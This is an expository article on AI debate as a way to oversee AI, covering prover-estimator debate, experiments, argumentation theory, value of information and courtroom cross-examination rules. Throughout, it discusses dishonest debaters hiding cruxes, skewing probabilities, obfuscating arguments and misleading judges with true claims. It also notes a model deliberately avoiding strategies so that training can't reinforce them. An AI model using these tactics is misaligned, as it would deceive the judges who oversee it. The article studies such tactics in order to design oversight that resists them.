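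The weighted draw's guarantee holds for each release separately, so a developer can repeat the debate until it is confident about that release. Li and colleagues call this a worst-case guarantee, in contrast to the average-case guarantee of prover-estimator debate. An average-case guarantee is enough for training, where a model plays many debates and learns from its total score, but it is much less useful to a developer deciding whether to release one particular change.

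The challenger's best policy under the weighted draw is also the same against every claimant, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other finds its best reply. In prover-estimator debate, a claimant that learned to recognise bad test reports through further training could pick one that the challenger had rated at 75 percent and say that this was too high, so the challenger would have to learn to recognise them too.

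For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the challenger several times for each update to the claimant. Buhl and colleagues add that a model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which would keep the debaters from reaching the equilibrium. As a partial check, they suggest training the challenger further while leaving the claimant unchanged. If the claimant's score hardly falls, the challenger was probably already close to its best reply.

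Prover-estimator debate has an advantage for honest claimants whose arguments are slightly too sensitive. Under the weighted draw with a limit of 2.5, a claimant that admits the third test report is wrong loses at once. Prover-estimator debate has no such cut-off, so in the one-level game above, the same claimant can still average at least 0.09 points, compared with 0.16 for an argument within the limit. The protocol also doesn't need anyone to calculate the sensitivity during the debate.

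### The experimental evidence

Guan and Hou ran the only direct test, and their small models did not learn to play well. They used reading-comprehension questions and replaced the human judge with two larger models. They updated the challenger in every training round and the claimant in every fifth, roughly as the theory recommends. The claimant's average reward stayed mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the challenger gave every sub-claim a probability near 50 percent, although it could read the whole passage.

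Guan and Hou trained the challenger to predict whether each sub-claim was true, using the squared error of its probabilities. This is stricter than the theory, which only requires probabilities good enough that the claimant can't tell which way they are wrong. They conclude that reinforcement learning can't reach the behavior that the protocol's incentives are meant to produce. The experiment can't separate that explanation from the limits of the models, which had trouble even writing relevant sub-claims. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. Guan and Hou suggest training the challenger separately until its probabilities are reliable, and then letting the two models compete.

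Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used much stronger models to study whether a challenger needs to adapt to its claimant at all. Its debates had no sub-claims or probabilities. A model proposed solutions to 28 programming, formal-proof and visual-puzzle problems, another copy of it criticised them, and a weaker model judged. Adding a critic often made the chosen solutions more accurate. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques, as a stand-in for training the critic, made no measurable difference compared with an ordinary critique. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the group has not yet tested debates that split a problem into sub-claims.

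## Choosing the claim on which the answer depends

Exposing a false claim does little good if the answer doesn't depend on it. If the third test report is the only false claim about the code release, exposing it doesn't change how safe the release is. Under the one-flaw standard of the original debate protocol, exposing it also makes a correct answer lose.

A judge could avoid this by allowing a challenge only if its outcome could change the answer. The debate would then be about the deciding claim, even if that claim is probably true. The weighted draw partly avoids the problem by favouring claims that matter more, but it still selects a test report 60 percent of the time. To apply the stricter rule, the judge needs a way to identify which claims the answer depends on. Argumentation theory, the study of how arguments defeat and defend one another, provides a precise method.

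### Which arguments survive

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to formalise the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". Dung's example is an exchange between two people whose countries are at war. The first blames the second's government for the lack of negotiations because it doesn't recognise the first's government. The second replies that the first's government doesn't recognise the second's either. At this point neither is ahead. The first then says that the second's government is a terrorist one, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange ends there, the first wins.

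Dung's model leaves out the content of the arguments and keeps only a list of which arguments attack which. A few definitions then pick out the sets of arguments that a reasonable person could hold:

- A set is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- A set defends an argument if, whenever something attacks that argument, a member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
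- A preferred set is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- The grounded set starts with the arguments that nothing attacks. It then takes in every argument that its members defend, and this step repeats until there is nothing to add.

The code release can supply a small example, with five arguments:

- A: The release is safe, because the tests passed.
- B: The tests ran on an old version of the code.
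- C: The build log shows that they ran on the current version.
- D: Measurements show that the billing page loads as fast as before.
- E: The change makes the billing page slower.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks E. Nothing attacks C or D, so both belong to the grounded set. C defends A against B, so A belongs to it too. B and E are excluded because C and D attack them and nothing defends them. The grounded set is therefore A, C and D, which is also the only preferred set.

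Suppose the challenger can add one more argument, and the claimant has no answer to it. If the argument defeats C, perhaps by showing that the build log comes from a different machine, then B stands and A falls. If it defeats D, perhaps by showing that someone took the measurements on an unusually quiet day, then E stands but A is unaffected. A judge who has to decide whether the release is safe should hear the attack on C and can ignore the one on D, even if the challenger is much more confident in the attack on D.

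An argument can affect A only if a chain of attacks leads from it to A, as one leads from C through B. Such a chain isn't always enough. If the challenger had already made a second objection to A that nobody could answer, A would be out whatever happened to C, and attacking C would waste a check.

In this example the grounded and preferred sets are the same. They can differ when arguments attack each other in a circle, as the first two arguments in the exchange about negotiations do. Each of those arguments attacks its only attacker, so each forms an admissible set by itself, and there are two preferred sets. The grounded set is empty because every argument is attacked. Dung gives a similar example about Richard Nixon, who was probably a pacifist given that he was a Quaker, but probably not given that he was a Republican. Someone who uses the grounded set draws no conclusion about Nixon,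 while someone who uses preferred sets may adopt either view.

If a judge accepts any answer in some preferred set, one claimant could win by arguing that the release is safe and another by arguing that it is unsafe. A judge who will act on the answer so has good reason to insist on the grounded set.

### Arguing one move at a time

A judge who cares only about A doesn't have to work out the whole grounded set. *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Modgil and Caminada, 2009) describes games in which a proponent puts forward an argument and an opponent tries to defeat it. They take turns, and each move must attack the other player's last argument. A player with no reply loses that line of argument, but can go back to an earlier point and try a different move.

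The proponent must be able to answer every attack the opponent could make, but one good answer to each is enough. In the code release example, the proponent plays A, the opponent replies with B, and the proponent replies with C. The opponent has no further move, so A stands. Neither player can bring up the speed of the billing page, because D and E aren't on any chain of attacks leading to A.

This rule keeps a debate on points relevant to the answer. In the physics debates between people, a dishonest debater could respond to a question about uneven ice with another question. In an argument game, that reply would be illegal because it attacks nothing. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, proposes a looser framework in which each move attacks or surrenders to an earlier move by the other side. A debater could return to an old point but would have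 to show which point the new move answers.

The games for grounded and preferred sets differ mainly in who may repeat an argument within a line. The two arguments about Nixon, for example, attack each other. In the grounded game, the proponent plays the first and the opponent replies with the second. The proponent's only possible reply is the first argument again, but it may not repeat itself, so it loses. In the preferred game, it is the opponent who may not repeat itself. The proponent can play its first argument again, which leaves the opponent with nothing to play.

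| | Grounded game | Preferred game |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not repeat an argument in the same line | the proponent | the opponent |
| Moves the opponent may answer with | any attack | any attack it hasn't yet used in that line |
| Extra condition on the proponent's arguments | none needed | they must not attack each other |
| Two arguments that attack only each other | the proponent loses | the proponent wins |

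The grounded game is harder for the proponent to win because the ban stops it from using an argument to defend that same argument. Every line of argument has to end with one the opponent can't attack. In the preferred game, the proponent only has to show that its position is coherent.

Caminada's *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* presents the preferred game as a kind of Socratic questioning. A player claims that a certain argument belongs to a consistent position. The questioner points out that the player must then reject everything that attacks this argument, and asks on what grounds. The questioner may not repeat a question, because it has already been answered, but the player may repeat an answer, because one argument can deal with several objections.

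The questioner wins if the player can't answer or contradicts itself. Suppose the player accepts X and rejects its attacker, Y, because Z defeats Y. If X attacks Z, the player can accept Z only by rejecting X, the argument it set out to defend.

Playing out every line of a game can take a lot of work. If each of the proponent's arguments has three possible attackers, there are 243 lines by the opponent's fifth move. Caminada warns that games based on such trees can grow exponentially. A debate that follows only one line avoids this work, but the opponent then has to choose which attack to make. Obfuscated arguments rely on the difficulty of this choice, since an opponent that can't tell which attack the proponent is unable to answer may well choose the wrong one.

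### Questions that could still change the verdict

Dung's model assumes that everyone knows all the arguments and attacks, but before a check, the judge and the debaters might not know whether an objection will hold up. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2024) therefore divides arguments and attacks into those that certainly exist and those that might not. Deciding whether each uncertain argument and attack exists produces a completion, which is an ordinary Dung framework.

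An argument is stable if it has the same status however the open questions are settled. The judge can then stop checking, even if many questions are still open. When an argument isn't stable, an open question is relevant if its answer would decide the argument's status under at least one way of settling all the others.

Suppose it is unclear whether the attacks on C and D in the code release will succeed. These two uncertainties give four completions. A falls in the two where the attack on C succeeds and stands in the other two, whatever happens to D. So the question about the build log is relevant to A, unlike the question about the page's speed. Once the judge has looked into the build log, A is stable, because the outcome of the attack on D can't change whether A stands.

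The same definitions work for a combining rule. If the judge has checked none of the four numbered claims about the release, all of them are relevant. Claim 4, the third test report, would decide whether the release is safe if claim 1 were true and exactly one of the other reports were correct. If the judge then confirms claims 2 and 3, claim 4 stops being relevant. If the judge finds that claim 1 is false, the release is unsafe and no other claim is relevant. The list of relevant claims can therefore shrink after every check, and fixing it at the start of the debate would waste some checks on claims that no longer affect the answer.

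Which questions are relevant also depends on the standard an argument has to meet. In an example adapted from Odekerken, Borg and Bex, P attacks Q, and Q attacks R. S also attacks R, while S and T attack each other. It is unknown whether P exists, whether S exists, and whether R attacks Q in return. The eight completions fall into four groups:

| P exists? | S exists? | R attacks Q? | R is in the grounded set? | R is in some preferred set? |
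|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | either | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | either | no | yes |
| no | either | yes | no | yes |
| no | either | no | no | no |

For R to be in the grounded set, P must exist to defeat Q, and S must not exist, because S and T attack each other and T's attack isn't enough to defeat S. Whether R attacks Q makes no difference. If R only has to be in some preferred set, T's attack is a sufficient defense against S, so it doesn't matter whether S exists. But R's attack on Q now matters, because it can defend R when P doesn't exist.

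Finding the relevant questions can be slow, because the number of completions doubles with each open question. With 20 questions there can be more than a million. Odekerken, Borg and Bex show that when the standard is the grounded set, deciding whether a question is relevant is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case but a proposed solution is quick to check. A debate could use this by having the challenger describe a situation in which its chosen claim would decide the answer. The judge, or a simple program, would only have to confirm that the verdict flips in that situation.

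This works less well when the standard is membership in every preferred set. Deciding relevance is then two levels higher in the polynomial hierarchy, the usual ranking of hard problems, and even checking the challenger's proposed situation can be difficult.

Typical cases may be easier than the worst ones. Odekerken, in *Finding Relevant Updates in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2024), wrote programs to list the relevant questions and ran them on randomly generated frameworks in which 10 to 40 percent of the arguments and attacks were uncertain. The programs first discarded anything with no chain of attacks leading to the argument of interest. Under the grounded standard, 86 of the 100 frameworks with 250 arguments finished within the one-minute limit, and those 86 took about two seconds on average. A harder test, equivalent to asking whether an argument is in some preferred set,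 was feasible for frameworks about a tenth of that size.

A system that takes reports of online trade fraud already uses stability to stop asking questions once further answers couldn't change its conclusion. Hundreds of people have used it each day since September 2019. The system works with structured arguments, which have premises and rules of inference. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues have since studied both stability and relevance for arguments of this kind in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) extends relevance from single arguments to whole sets, which would suit an answer that depends on several arguments at once.

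Relevance is yes-or-no, however. A question counts as relevant even if its answer would affect the verdict only in a very unlikely situation. A judge who can check only one of four relevant claims needs a way to rank them.

### Finding a crux together

An informal way to find the most important claim comes from CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. In a 2017 article, Duncan Sabien describes a technique called double crux. Two people who disagree about a statement look for a second statement with three properties:

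- They disagree about the second statement too.
- The person who believes the first statement would give it up on learning that the second is false.
- The person who rejects the first statement would accept it on learning that the second is true.

For example, two people might disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. They might find that their disagreement depends on whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. They would then have made progress before looking for evidence, because they would agree about what would settle the matter. The second claim should ideally be more concrete than the first. If they still can't test it, they can look for a crux for that claim.

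A crux in this sense depends on why a particular person believes something. If one of the two supports uniforms because they save parents money, evidence about how students judge each other won't change that person's mind. In the code release, the combining rule determines what counts as a crux for both debaters, because it specifies in advance what would make the release unsafe.

Some beliefs have no single crux. Sabien mentions a person who has eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough, and advises such people to say so and carry on as best they can. The three test reports are a small example, since any two of them are enough.

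Double crux also requires good faith. Sabien observes that in an ordinary argument, people have an incentive to hide what their beliefs depend on, so that their opponents' attacks miss. AI debaters in a zero-sum game have the same incentive, because a claimant that admitted which claim its answer depended on would show the challenger where to attack. Even an honest claimant might name the wrong claim, since Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* that language models are poor at predicting the cruxes of their own reasoning.

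### What a check is worth

Decision theory offers a way to rank claims without anyone's cooperation. The value of information is the improvement in a decision that a person can expect from learning something before making it. To calculate it, the judge needs four probabilities:

- *p*, the probability that the answer is right, before any check
- *q*, the probability that the claim is true
- *p_T*, the probability that the answer is right if the claim turns out to be true
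- *p_F*, the probability that the answer is right if the claim turns out to be false

These four quantities must satisfy *p* = *q* × *p_T* + (1 − *q*) × *p_F*. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models come up with informative questions about future events, uses the same quantities.

Without a check, the judge's best policy is to accept the answer if *p* is above one half and reject it otherwise. The verdict is then right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*), meaning the larger of the two numbers. After a check, the judge can apply the same policy to *p_T* or *p_F*. The value of the check is the difference:

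*V* = *q* × max(*p_T*, 1 − *p_T*) + (1 − *q*) × max(*p_F*, 1 − *p_F*) − max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

If the judge would give the same verdict whether the claim was true or false, challenging the claim is wasted effort and *V* is zero. *V* is never negative, because the judge can always ignore what it learns.

Suppose the judge thinks claim 1 about the code release is 95 percent likely to be true and each of the three test reports is 70 percent likely to be correct, independently of the others. The chance that at least two reports are correct is

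0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The release is therefore safe with probability 0.95 × 0.784, or about 0.745. Without a check, the judge accepts the release and is wrong 25.5 percent of the time.

If the judge checks claim 1 and it is true, the probability that the release is safe rises to 0.784, and the judge still accepts the release. If claim 1 is false, which happens 5 percent of the time, the release is certainly unsafe and the judge rejects it. The check corrects a wrong verdict only in those cases, so it raises the probability of a correct verdict by 0.05.

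If the judge checks claim 2 and it is true, only one of the other two reports has to be correct. The probability that the release is safe rises to 0.95 × 0.91, or about 0.865, and the judge accepts it. If claim 2 is false, both of the other reports have to be correct, and the probability falls to 0.95 × 0.49, or about 0.466. The judge now rejects the release, but this is nearly a coin toss. The check is worth

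0.7 × 0.8645 + 0.3 × 0.5345 − 0.7448 ≈ 0.021

Checking claim 1 therefore reduces the chance of a wrong verdict more than twice as much, although claim 1 is the least doubtful of the four. A challenger that attacked the weakest step would choose a test report. The numbers for 100,000 releases show where the difference comes from:

| Claim checked | Times it is false | Unsafe releases the check stops | Safe releases it stops | Wrong verdicts avoided |
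|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Claim 2 | 30,000 | 16,035 | 13,965 | 2,070 |

Of the 100,000 releases, 25,520 are unsafe. Claim 2 is false in 63 percent of these and claim 1 in only 20 percent, so checking the weakest step catches far more of them. But claim 2 is also false in many safe releases, so the judge rejects almost as many safe releases as unsafe ones, which cancels most of the benefit.

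The two ways of choosing differ only when some claims matter more than others. In a chain of reasoning where every step must be true, all the steps matter equally. If the conclusion is more likely true than false, the value of checking a step equals the probability that it is false, so the best step to check is the weakest one.

### When the judge's numbers are wrong

The result for the code release depends on rather precise probabilities. If the judge thought each test report was 66 percent likely to be correct instead of 70, checking a report would be worth 0.059, and claim 1 would no longer be the better choice. At 73 percent, checking one report would be worth nothing, because the judge would accept the release even if the report turned out to be wrong. Few people can tell a 66 percent chance from a 73 percent chance. A claimant could therefore keep the judge from checking the test reports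 by making them sound slightly more reliable than they are. A rule based on the value of information would need to reward honest probabilities, as prover-estimator debate tries to do.

The calculation also assumes that the reports fail independently. If they all came from one machine and were always right or wrong together, the chance of a wrong verdict without a check would be 33.5 percent. Checking any one report would then be worth 0.30, six times as much as checking claim 1.

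The choice also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The formula treats accepting an unsafe release and rejecting a safe one as equally harmful. Suppose instead that accepting an unsafe release does twice as much harm. Checking claim 1 then prevents 10,000 units of harm per 100,000 releases. Checking claim 2 prevents 32,070 units and causes 13,965, a net reduction of 18,105, so claim 2, the weakest step, is now clearly the better one to check.

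The best first check can also change if the judge is allowed more than one. With two checks, the best plan begins with a test report. If that report is correct, the judge checks claim 1 next, and if it is wrong, the judge checks another report. This plan cuts the chance of a wrong verdict by 0.125, while the best plan that begins with claim 1 cuts it by only 0.056. If the judge finds that claim 1 is true and then that a report is wrong, the release is still 49 percent likely to be safe, so rejecting it is barely better than accepting it.

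Measuring information differently can have a similar effect. Reber and colleagues quote scores from *CruxBench* in bits, which measure how much uncertainty an answer removes, whether or not the answer changes a decision. Checking claim 2 is worth 0.120 bits and checking claim 1 is worth 0.104.

The example therefore supports checking the least doubtful claim only when the judge has a single check, both kinds of mistake are equally serious, and the probabilities are about right. Even when these conditions don't hold, the value of a check depends both on how doubtful the claim is and on how much the answer depends on it.

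### Disputes over what matters

The methods from argumentation theory don't need probabilities, but they need a list of the arguments and attacks. In the example with five arguments, the speed of the billing page doesn't affect whether the release is safe. But if a slow page makes payments time out, so that customers pay twice, then E attacks A, and the measurements in D become part of the claimant's defence. An unanswered attack on D would then defeat A. Someone who left E's attack on A out of the graph would dismiss this decisive challenge to D as irrelevant.

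Incomplete frameworks don't remove this problem, because they allow for doubt only about arguments that are already on the list. A dishonest claimant that drew up the list could leave out the connection that could weaken its case.

Both debaters would also have reasons to misrepresent which claims the answer depends on. A claimant whose claim is about to fail can say that the answer never depended on it. Sometimes this is true, as with the third test report when the other two are correct. A challenger that has found a trivial mistake can say that everything depends on it. If the judge has to settle such disputes case by case, it needs additional checks to decide where to use the first check.

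The debaters can prevent some of these disputes by agreeing on a combining rule before they start, as the weighted draw requires. This is easy for the code release, where the rule is a single sentence. It can be harder in an argument about school uniforms or the safety of a drug, where the disagreement may largely be about how much each consideration matters.

Another partial remedy comes from the physics debates, which let a debater concede an objection and continue. A claimant that calls a claim unimportant could be made to give it up and defend the answer without it. If a claimant in the code release concedes that one test report is wrong, both of the others must be correct, and the probability that the release is safe falls to about 47 percent. The answer then depends on both remaining reports, so the claimant can no longer treat either as unimportant. An honest claimant that doesn't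 need the claim loses little by conceding it.

Knowing which claims the answer depends on helps least in a long argument that needs every step. In an obfuscated argument with a million essential steps, any step could be the crux. A rule that restricts the challenger to relevant claims then excludes none of them, and the challenger still has to find the false one.

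## What courts require a cross-examiner to challenge

Common-law courts, such as those of England, Australia and the United States, have spent centuries deciding which statements a party must, may or may not dispute. A witness first answers questions from the side that called them (direct examination) and then from the other side (cross-examination). As in the original debate protocol, the cross-examiner chooses what to attack. Courts add rules about what follows from that choice, partly to catch false evidence and partly to protect truthful witnesses.

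### The duty to put the point to the witness

In August 1891, nine residents of Hampstead in London signed a document asking a solicitor, Cecil Dunn, to take their neighbour James Browne before the magistrates for annoying them. Browne sued Dunn for libel, claiming the document was a sham that Dunn had drawn up to injure him. Six of the signers testified that they really had wanted Dunn to act for them. Browne's lawyer did not question two of them, and asked the others only about their quarrels with Browne. The jury still found that the document was a sham and awarded Browne £20.

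In *Browne v Dunn* (1893), the House of Lords upheld an appeal court's decision to set that verdict aside. Lord Herschell held that a party who intends to argue that a witness is not telling the truth on some point must challenge the witness on it during cross-examination, while the witness can still explain. Lord Halsbury treated the lawyer's silence as an admission that the six had told the truth. If they had, Dunn was acting for real clients and Browne had no case.

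Under this rule, the cross-examiner may choose what to attack, but any claim left unchallenged counts as accepted, even a false one that the cross-examiner overlooked. In the code release, a challenger that questioned only the third test report could not argue at the end that the change also affects the login service. If it doubts both claims, it has to challenge both, and the claimant has to defend both.

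This requirement stops a party from winning by saving an objection until nobody can answer it. It also makes trials longer, because a careful lawyer will challenge every point that might matter later. Lord Herschell accepted this drawback, and thought that too much cross-examination could be fairer to a witness than none.

The UK Supreme Court's *TUI UK Ltd (Respondent) v Griffiths (Appellant)* (2023) applied the rule to an expert witness. Mr Griffiths had fallen seriously ill on a package holiday in Turkey and sued the travel company, TUI. A microbiologist, Professor Pennington, concluded in a report that the hotel's food and drink had probably caused the illness. TUI didn't cross-examine Pennington or call its own expert on the cause. In closing, it argued that the report left out parts of the reasoning and did not expressly rule out other causes. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the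 claim.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this and found for Griffiths. It accepted that the report was terse and could have given more reasons, but nobody had asked Pennington to supply them. TUI's written questions before the trial did not focus on the points it later criticised. A missing explanation is weak evidence of a mistake if the person who could provide it never had the chance. The same is true in a debate when the claimant argues briefly and the challenger complains about the gaps only after the claimant's last turn.

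Courts relax the duty when a challenge would achieve little. Lord Morris said in 1893 that some stories are so incredible that the best cross-examination is to ask the witness to leave the box. The UK Supreme Court listed seven exceptions, which include:

- points that are collateral (beside the main issue) or insignificant;
- evidence that is manifestly unbelievable;
- an expert's bare assertion, with no reasoning to support it;
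- an obvious mistake on the face of an expert's report;
- criticisms that the expert has already had a fair chance to answer in writing.

None of these helps a challenger that knows an argument is wrong but can't say where. Such a challenger has no particular point to put to the claimant, so an obfuscated argument would do well under this rule. The duty improves completeness, because the claimant can answer each objection to a sound argument, but it doesn't help anyone find the flaw in an unsound one.

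### What the cross-examiner may ask about

*Browne v Dunn* sets out what a party must raise in cross-examination, but other rules limit what it can raise. English courts let a cross-examiner ask about anything relevant to the case, even if the witness has not mentioned it. American federal courts are stricter. *§ 20.04 Scope of Cross-Examination* explains that Rule 611(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits questions to the subjects of the direct examination and the witness's credibility. The judge can allow other subjects, but the lawyer must then normally ask about them as if on direct examination, without leading questions, which suggest the answer.

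Suppose a claimant calls the engineer who ran the three tests on the code release and asks only about the tests. Under the American rule, the challenger can ask how the engineer ran them and whether the engineer would gain from the release. It can't ask whether the change affects the login service unless the judge allows it or the challenger later calls the engineer as its own witness. The English rule lets the challenger ask about the login service during the same cross-examination.

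The American rule lets each side present its case in the order it prefers. But it also gives a party some control over what its own witness has to defend, because the party can avoid subjects on which the witness would do badly. Federal judges reduce this control by interpreting the limit very generously, and usually allow questions about anything the direct testimony implied. If the engineer had said that the release was safe, the other side could probably ask about the login service too.

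Strictly limiting a challenger to questions about its opponent's claims would do more harm in a debate than in court. The challenger could not counter the physics debaters who misled the judge with true claims.

### Contradicting a witness on a side issue

A third rule applies after the witness has answered. In 1847 an English court heard *The Attorney-General v Hitchcock*, a case about whether Hitchcock had made malt in a cistern without paying the tax. Hitchcock's lawyer asked a prosecution witness whether he had ever said that tax officers had offered him money for his evidence. The witness denied it, and the court did not let the defence call another witness to testify that he had said it.

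The judges asked whether the party could have proved the same fact as part of its own case. If so, it may bring other evidence to contradict the witness. If not, the point is collateral, and the cross-examiner has to accept the witness's answer. Bias is an exception, so the defence could have proved that the witness had taken a bribe, but not that someone had offered him one, because an offer didn't show that he was biased.

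This rule lets the cross-examiner ask about a statement but protects the statement from a second check. It is meant to stop a simple trial from branching into an unlimited number of smaller ones, so it resembles the relevance test from argumentation theory.

The High Court of Australia's *Piddington v Bennett and Wood Proprietary Limited* (1940) shows what evidence the rule can exclude. Albert Piddington had been hit by a motorcycle, remembered nothing of the collision and relied on two eyewitnesses. One of them, Donnellan, said in cross-examination that he had been in the area to run an errand at a bank for a Major Jarvie. The defence then called the bank's manager, who produced a record showing no transactions on Jarvie's account that day. The jury found for the defence. The High Court ordered a new trial by three votes to two, holding that the trial judge should not have admitted the manager's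 evidence and that it could have affected the verdict.

Whether Donnellan went to the bank may bear on whether he was there to see the accident, though not on whether the motorcyclist was careless. Suppose a juror thinks there is an 80 percent chance that he was there. If the bank's records would fail to show his errand 5 percent of the time when he was telling the truth and 40 percent of the time when he was not, the manager's evidence lowers that chance to 33 percent. Checking a claim can therefore greatly change how far to believe the person making it, even when the answer does not directly depend on that claim.

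But the manager also agreed that people do many things at a bank that leave no written record. If 30 percent of genuine errands go unrecorded instead of 5 percent, the chance that Donnellan saw the accident falls only to 75 percent. To choose between these figures, the court would have to investigate how the bank kept its records, which is the kind of side trial the rule exists to prevent.

Such a check is more useful when the judge has to take more on trust. The jury could not replay the accident, so it had to decide whether to believe Donnellan. When a debate ends on a statement the judge can look up, such as the version number of a software library, the debater's general honesty matters much less.

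### Questions that win cases

Within these rules, advocates choose the questions that help their side. Irving Younger, an American lawyer and law professor, gave the best-known advice, the "ten commandments" of cross-examination, in a lecture in the 1970s. He told advocates to be brief, make no more than about three points, and ask only leading questions whose answers they already know. They should not let the witness explain, should stop before asking one question too many, and should wait until the closing speech to explain the significance of the answers.

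This is good advice for winning, but it can work against accuracy. Unlike a judge, who can ignore a useless answer, an advocate risks getting a damaging one that the jury will remember. If the jury favours the advocate's side for a bad reason, following the advice means avoiding the question that would do most to correct the jury. Stopping witnesses from explaining also keeps out the clarifications that *Browne v Dunn* is meant to allow. In England, an advocate who followed Younger would still have to put an accusation to the witness before making it in a closing speech.

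A challenger in a zero-sum debate has similar incentives. It benefits from questions that make a true claim look false and has no reason to ask ones that show the claimant was right. To guard against this, the claimant can reply and the judge can check the disputed step.

Many lawyers also think an honest witness is hard to damage. In *Cross examination of difficult witnesses*, a speech to the bar in Queensland, the Australian judge Owens (2026) described the most difficult witness as honest, reliable and calm, with a good memory. Owens thought that the more difficult a witness is, the less an advocate can probably do. If so, cross-examination would mostly damage bad evidence.

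Experiments suggest that cross-examination can make witnesses' accounts less accurate. In 2003, the psychologists Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne tested children aged five and six who had visited a police station. The children first answered neutral questions about the visit. In a later interview, the questioner tried to talk them out of their answers with leading and sceptical questions modelled on lawyers' questions. About 85 percent changed at least one answer, and a third changed all of them. They gave up correct answers as well as wrong ones, and their accounts became less accurate as a result.

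In 2006, Zajac and Hayne repeated the experiment with children aged nine and ten. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one, but the children changed over 40 percent of their correct answers. Tim Valentine and Katie Maras (2011) showed adults a film of a crime and had them cross-examined about it some weeks later. Nearly three-quarters changed at least one answer, and their accuracy fell.

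Cross-examination can make a good witness less accurate even if it changes a larger share of wrong answers than correct ones, because the witness starts with more correct answers. Suppose a witness answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. If cross-examination makes the witness change 40 percent of the correct answers, 32 of them become wrong. Even if it also corrects all 20 wrong answers, the witness ends up with only 68 right.

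These experiments measured what witnesses said, not what juries decided. A jury can discount an answer that a child gave under pressure, and may learn something from the way a witness responds. But the results undermine the idea that a true statement will survive a challenge because it is true.

### Asking a debater what it meant

Lawyers also use cross-examination to hold witnesses to their earlier words. In American courts, *Rule 613. Witness's Prior Statement* has since December 2024 normally required a party to give a witness the chance to explain or deny an inconsistent earlier statement before introducing other evidence of it. The US Supreme Court (2026) amended a second rule, effective December 1, 2026, to let a party use any inconsistent earlier statement by a testifying witness as evidence of what happened. Under the old version, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules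 Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note*, a party could use a statement made outside a formal proceeding only to discredit the witness.

Both rules assume that the witness has made two conflicting statements. A debater can avoid contradicting itself by using a statement that has two meanings, as in the physics debate about the iceberg that loses its trapped air.

Asking the debater what it means doesn't solve this, because by then it knows which part of its argument is under attack. The OpenAI team therefore let the opponent question an earlier copy of the debater. The rules in *Writeup* work as follows:

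1. The opponent chooses something the debater wrote earlier in the debate.
2. It writes a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of the debater as it was immediately after writing that text.
3. The copy, which knows nothing of what has happened since, answers in up to 200 characters.
4. The opponent can show the judge the question and answer in place of an argument.

In the iceberg debate, the opponent asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says the phrase means only the ice, the opponent attacks the conclusion that the water spills over, because it doesn't follow. If the copy says the phrase includes the air, the opponent attacks the claim that the displacement increases, because the air escapes instead of sinking lower in the water. If the copy avoids the question, the opponent can show the judge the evasion.

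The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges a debater chooses to show. A debater can also use the questioning early to find out which claims both sides accept.

The rules let the opponent ask the same question perhaps ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If copies of a dishonest debater give a second meaning 30 percent of the time, ten attempts have a 97 percent chance of producing it at least once. But if an honest debater's copies misread a question 5 percent of the time, ten attempts have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one misreading. The judge could tell these two debaters apart much more easily by seeing all ten answers.

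### Why frozen copies extend the theory

Ambiguity also limits the formal version of debate. The halving protocol works for problems in PSPACE because the program's memory is small enough for the judge to read. If the memory is larger than the whole transcript, the claimant can only describe it loosely.

The first round still works because both sides know exactly how the program starts and what final state the claimant has asserted. One midpoint state follows from the start, and a different one would lead to the false ending. The challenger can ask about a bit on which the two differ, and then knows which half to attack. Later, the debate may reach a part of the run whose start, middle and end are all loosely described. Each description may then have exponentially many readings, and the challenger can't identify the false half with a manageable number of questions.

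A copy of the claimant, frozen at the start of the debate, can give the value of any bit of memory at any moment in the run. Together, its possible answers form a full record of the run, although nobody writes that record out. The proof assumes that the challenger is a copy of the same system and can predict those answers. The challenger can therefore find which half of the record contains an error, then keep halving until one step is left. If the claimant now gives a different value for a bit in that step, the challenger shows the judge the frozen copy's answer.

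With this addition, debate can settle problems in NEXP, where every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP includes all of PSPACE and is thought to include much more.

For example, imagine a map with 2^100 countries, about 10^30, and a short program that checks whether any two of them share a border. The claimant says the map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. Nobody could write out such a colouring, so the challenger names two neighbouring countries and asks one frozen copy for the colour of the first and another for the colour of the second.

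Neither copy sees the other's question, so each has to answer from a plan that covers the whole map. If three colours are not enough, every plan gives some pair of neighbouring countries the same colour, and the challenger wins by naming that pair. If a copy answered at random, the challenger could ask about the same country repeatedly and show the judge that the answers differed. The judge reads only 204 bits, 200 to name the two countries and four to give their colours. In an ordinary debate, a claimant asked about both countries could say that one is red and the other is blue.

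### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

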